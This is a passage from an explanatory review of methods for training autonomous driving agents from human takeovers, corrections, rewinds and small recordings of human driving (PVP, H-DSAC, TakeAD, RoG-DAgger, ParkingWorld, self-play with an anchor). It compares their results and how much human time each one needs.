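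Consistent corrections change the agent more than contradictory ones, because a label pulls on an action's mean with a strength equal to the gap between them divided by σ². If inconsistent corrections label an action +1 and −1 equally often, its mean settles at 0, as in PVP, but σ settles at 1, so another +1 label pulls with a strength of only 1. If the labels agree and the typical gap is 0.1, σ² is 0.01 and a label at that distance pulls with a strength of 0.1/0.01 = 10.

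In MetaDrive, H-DSAC reached a success rate of 0.83 ± 0.05 and PVP reached 0.80 ± 0.03, each with a human driving about 15,000 of the 50,000 steps. With three runs per method, that gap is weak evidence that H-DSAC succeeds more often. The difference in crashes is clearer, with 0.31 per test drive for H-DSAC and 0.65 for PVP.

For the road test, the car drove round a campus route among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Its laser scanner and detection software turned the surroundings into 240 distances, the same format as in MetaDrive, so the agent did not have to learn to recognise objects. The agent also received the next 30 checkpoints. The supervisor could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps. The researchers reported this as about two hours, but at ten steps a second it takes 2 hours 47 minutes.

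For the first 17 minutes, the car behaved almost randomly and the supervisor took over often. After 67 minutes, it could drive straight, though unsteadily. Takeovers rose again at about 83 minutes, when the researchers introduced more complex traffic, but had fallen again by 100 minutes. After 2 hours 13 minutes, the car could complete the route unaided. In later tests, it finished the training route, and on a second route it steered round an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy junction.

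This is good evidence that a person can train a car on a real road within an afternoon, but much weaker evidence of how good the method is. The researchers report no speed, number of test drives or count of near misses, and they show the takeover rate only as a curve. They also ran all the comparison methods only in simulation, so PVP or plain cloning might have learned the same route as quickly.

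Slower-moving robots have needed less training time. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* describes how PVP's developers trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot with a version of the method called PVP4Real. Training took less than 15 minutes, with no reward and no earlier training.

The robot experiment shows that PVP can work with real sensors and motors, but not that a supervisor could react in time at road speeds. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 0.8 metres in the 0.83 seconds that alerted test drivers needed to respond. A car at 50 km/h covers 11.5 metres in that time and then needs about 14 more to brake. A 1,500 kg car at that speed also has nearly 6,000 times the kinetic energy of a 50 kg robot moving at 1 m/s. And a robot on a pavement can usually stop when the situation is unclear, whereas a car that stops in a moving lane creates a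 new danger.

### Live correction without reinforcement learning

If a person corrects the agent as it drives, the agent might not need reinforcement learning at all. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, relied on behaviour cloning. They took three existing navigation models, let each drive in CARLA, and had people correct it with a keyboard. A small additional network learned what the person would do and the probability P that the person would take over. The car then carried out a blend:

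$$a = P\,a_{\text{human}} + (1-P)\,a_{\text{base}}$$

In one recorded correction, the existing model steered at −0.16 and the person at −0.34. With P = 0.9, the car would steer at about −0.32. Blending works when the two actions differ only in degree. But if the model would pass an obstacle on the left and the person would pass it on the right, blending them with P near 0.5 steers the car into the obstacle.

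The best of the three models, LMDrive, improved on every length of route. Its driving score, which combines distance completed with a penalty for violations, rose from 27 to 36 out of 100 on long routes and from 52 to 73 on the shortest. Shi and colleagues also report fewer violations, but all three models' violation scores got worse on long routes. LMDrive's fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 1 means no violations. A car that gets further has more opportunities to break a rule, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean it drove less carefully.

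With human driving capped at 1,500 frames, LMDrive scored no better on long routes than it did without corrections. It scored 31 with a cap of 3,000 frames and 34 with 4,500. When the researchers trained the network once on a fixed dataset instead of in repeated rounds, the score fell to 13, less than half that of the uncorrected model. The drivers' experience made little difference, as corrections from inexperienced drivers led to a score of 34.5, compared with 35.6 for experienced ones.

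The experiment shows that cloning can improve a model that already drives, but without a reinforcement-learning baseline it can't show whether a value function would help further. The Tianjin group's simulator results test this more directly. IWR, which only clones, reached a success rate of 0.70 after a person had driven 37,100 steps, and crashed 4.0 times per test drive. PVP reached 0.80 after 15,700 human-driven steps and crashed 0.65 times. Value learning appears to save a good deal of human driving when the agent starts with little skill. Nobody has made the same comparison for an agent as capable as LMDrive.

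### Takeovers as extra training for a finished system

Companies that test cars on public roads already pay safety drivers and record each takeover. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, wanted to learn from such recordings but found none publicly available. They replaced the driver with PDM-Lite, a hand-written program that reads the exact position of every road user from the CARLA simulator. Zhong and colleagues built on the same program for RoG-DAgger, and no person drove in either experiment.

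In TakeAD, the driving program PDM-Lite runs alongside a camera-based agent. PDM-Lite takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the agent's by more than 0.2. The agent first learns by imitation from PDM-Lite's actions and the agent's original training data. It then learns to prefer each of PDM-Lite's actions to its own, much as in PPL but without the predicted states.

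The first round of takeovers, using both cloning and preferences, raised the success rate on 220 test routes from 25% to 35%. Cloning alone raised it to 30% and preferences alone to 33%, so preferences alone produced most of the gain. The rate reached 41% after four rounds and about 26,900 recorded samples, and a fifth round did not improve it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model, which detects traffic lights but not their colour.

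TakeAD teaches the agent what to do after a takeover. To make the takeover unnecessary, the agent also needs to learn what it should have done a second or two earlier. Copying the expert program's plans for those earlier states would often teach it manoeuvres that end in a collision. Zhong and colleagues calculated a collision rate of about 30% for such plans over the two seconds before a takeover. In the last second alone, the rate was 43%.

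RoG-DAgger changes the expert in three ways:

- When braking would not be enough, the program also tries paths shifted sideways by up to 3 metres, and inside junctions it tries three speeds for each. It predicts the outcome of each combination and uses only those that avoid a crash.
- In one of its two data-collection runs, it leaves the agent in control until ordinary braking would fail but another manoeuvre could still work.
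- It plans only around road users that the agent's camera can see.

The third change makes the expert a worse driver but a better teacher. Driving alone, the modified expert completed 82% of the routes without a violation, compared with 92% for PDM-Lite. But its student's success rate rose from 67% to 74%, while ordinary takeovers by PDM-Lite left the rate at 67%. The agent can't learn when to use a plan that depends on a car outside the camera's view. Human supervisors may cause the same problem, because they check their mirrors and look over their shoulders.

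The extra training data came to about 51,000 frames, or 43 minutes at 20 frames a second. A person could easily drive for that long, but the program could test up to 45 combinations of path and speed from a single state, using exact positions that no real car has. A recording of a real takeover contains only the manoeuvre the driver chose. RoG-DAgger's results therefore show how useful good corrections can be, but they don't show how much a team would gain from its safety drivers' recordings.

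### Rewinding a failed parking attempt

In *ParkingWorld*, a person corrects the agent but doesn't need to react quickly. The researchers scanned real car parks and rebuilt them as a simulator with realistic camera images. They started with an agent already trained to park by reinforcement learning. If the agent hits something, leaves the area or runs out of time, the simulator can return the car to the start of the attempt or to the last place where a person handed control back to the agent. The operator then demonstrates how to finish from there, and can try again if the first correction fails.

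The computer stores the failed attempt and the successful correction as a pair. During training it draws one step from each, so the agent trains on the mistake and its correction together. The method still uses a reward, with 50 points for parking, a penalty of 50 for a collision, and smaller terms for alignment, clearance and time.

| Agent | Success in simulation (200 trials) | Success on a real car (20 trials) |
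|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 68.5% | 55% |
| Human corrections, standard storage | 72% | 65% |
| Human corrections, paired with failures | 88% | 80% |

The gain in simulation is far larger than chance would produce. On the real car, the gain was 16 successes instead of 11, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in six. The real-car test is still valuable because the agent had not trained on that car and the ranking of the three agents stayed the same.

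The researchers don't state how long the operator worked. They found that with more correction, performance rose quickly at first and could then decline, although it stayed above the starting level. They suspect that the mouse and keyboard produced jerky corrections and that the agent began to overfit to them. HACO had similar trouble with the gamepad.

Rewinding solves the problem of late takeovers for any task that a simulator can reproduce, because the operator can watch the whole failure before deciding what to do about it. On a road, the supervisor has only one chance to take over and must do so before the crash.

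### Half an hour of driving as an anchor

Self-play can produce a capable driver without any human data, but nothing in a reward for arriving safely makes the agent drive as people expect. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* adds a small recording to correct this. The researchers first clone 30 minutes of human driving and freeze the clone, which they call the anchor, τ. They then train a new agent π by self-play for 20 billion steps, with a reward of +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The training loss is

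$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(\tau(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where D_KL measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the anchor's, and λ is 0.075. The penalty is large when the agent almost never does what the anchor would often do. Because it applies to states that the agent itself reaches, the recording influences the agent well beyond the roads it covers.

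The anchor is a poor driver. It reached its goal without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of tests, but it was good enough to shape the agent's style. The researchers tested the finished agents on new scenes among replayed human traffic:

| Human driving in the anchor | Collisions the agent caused | Left the road | Clean arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
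| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With thirty minutes of human driving data, the agent caused two thirds fewer collisions but left the road more often, so the share of clean arrivals hardly changed. The data mainly changed how the agent drove. Without the human data as an anchor, it reached its goal in 38 steps on average. The anchored agent took 64 steps, kept longer gaps and gave way at junctions. Its worst collision changed the car's speed by 7.4 m/s, compared with 14.8 m/s for the agent without an anchor.

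The 30 minutes of driving were not the only human data used. The simulator took its road layouts, starting positions and goals from recorded traffic, up to 50,000 scenes of nine seconds each, or 125 hours. The agent depended on the variety of these scenes, though it didn't copy the driving in them. The 30 minutes came from 200 separate scenes. The bounds for behaviour cloning depend on the number of drives, not on minutes, so these scenes should teach more than half an hour on one road would.

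Whether self-play is essential is less clear. In the same study, agents trained alone among replayed traffic caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of tests in such traffic, although they did worse when every car used the same policy. In *DriveZero* (2026), self-play with up to ten other cars gave no consistent advantage over training one car at a time. Replayed drivers can't react to the agent, so tests in replayed traffic measure whether it fits in with what people did, not how people would respond to it.

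### Where an hour of human time goes

The methods ask different things of a person and depend on different preparation:

| Method | The person's task | Human time | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | Stop the car when it leaves its lane | 15 minutes | A private road, settings tuned in a simulator |
| H-DSAC | Watch throughout and correct | 2 hours 47 minutes | Object detection, a route with checkpoints |
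| Shi and colleagues | Correct a trained model | Not reported | A pretrained driving model, CARLA |
| ParkingWorld | Watch, then repair failures after a rewind | Not reported | A pretrained agent, a reward, scanned car parks |
| TakeAD and RoG-DAgger | None during the extra training | None | A pretrained model, an expert program with exact positions |
| Self-play with an anchor | Drive normally | 30 minutes | A reward, 20 billion steps, up to 50,000 recorded scenes |

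After an hour of supervision with H-DSAC, an untrained car can almost drive straight. This is a poor use of the supervisor's time if a good simulator is available, because an agent can learn to stay in its lane in simulation without supervision. Pretraining the agent lets the supervisor focus on harder mistakes. ParkingWorld's agent already succeeded in two thirds of its attempts, so the operator could concentrate on the rest.

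When an agent is anchored to human driving, the first half-hour of recordings helps a great deal and the next 29 hours add almost nothing measurable. A team that has recorded 30 minutes might therefore do better to spend its next hour correcting the agent's remaining failures. In the 200 scenes with the most interaction, the agent anchored to 30 minutes of driving still caused collisions in 2.6% of tests, about four times its usual rate. No published experiment has combined an anchor with human takeovers to test whether an hour of correction would reduce these collisions.

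The choice also depends on how well a simulator matches the road. The anchored agent trained in 15 hours on one graphics card, but its simulator supplied the exact position of nearby road users, and the agent has not driven a real car. H-DSAC's agent trained with the same imperfect sensors it would later rely on. A team without an accurate simulator has to train this way, on a real vehicle, with a safety driver who stays alert throughout.
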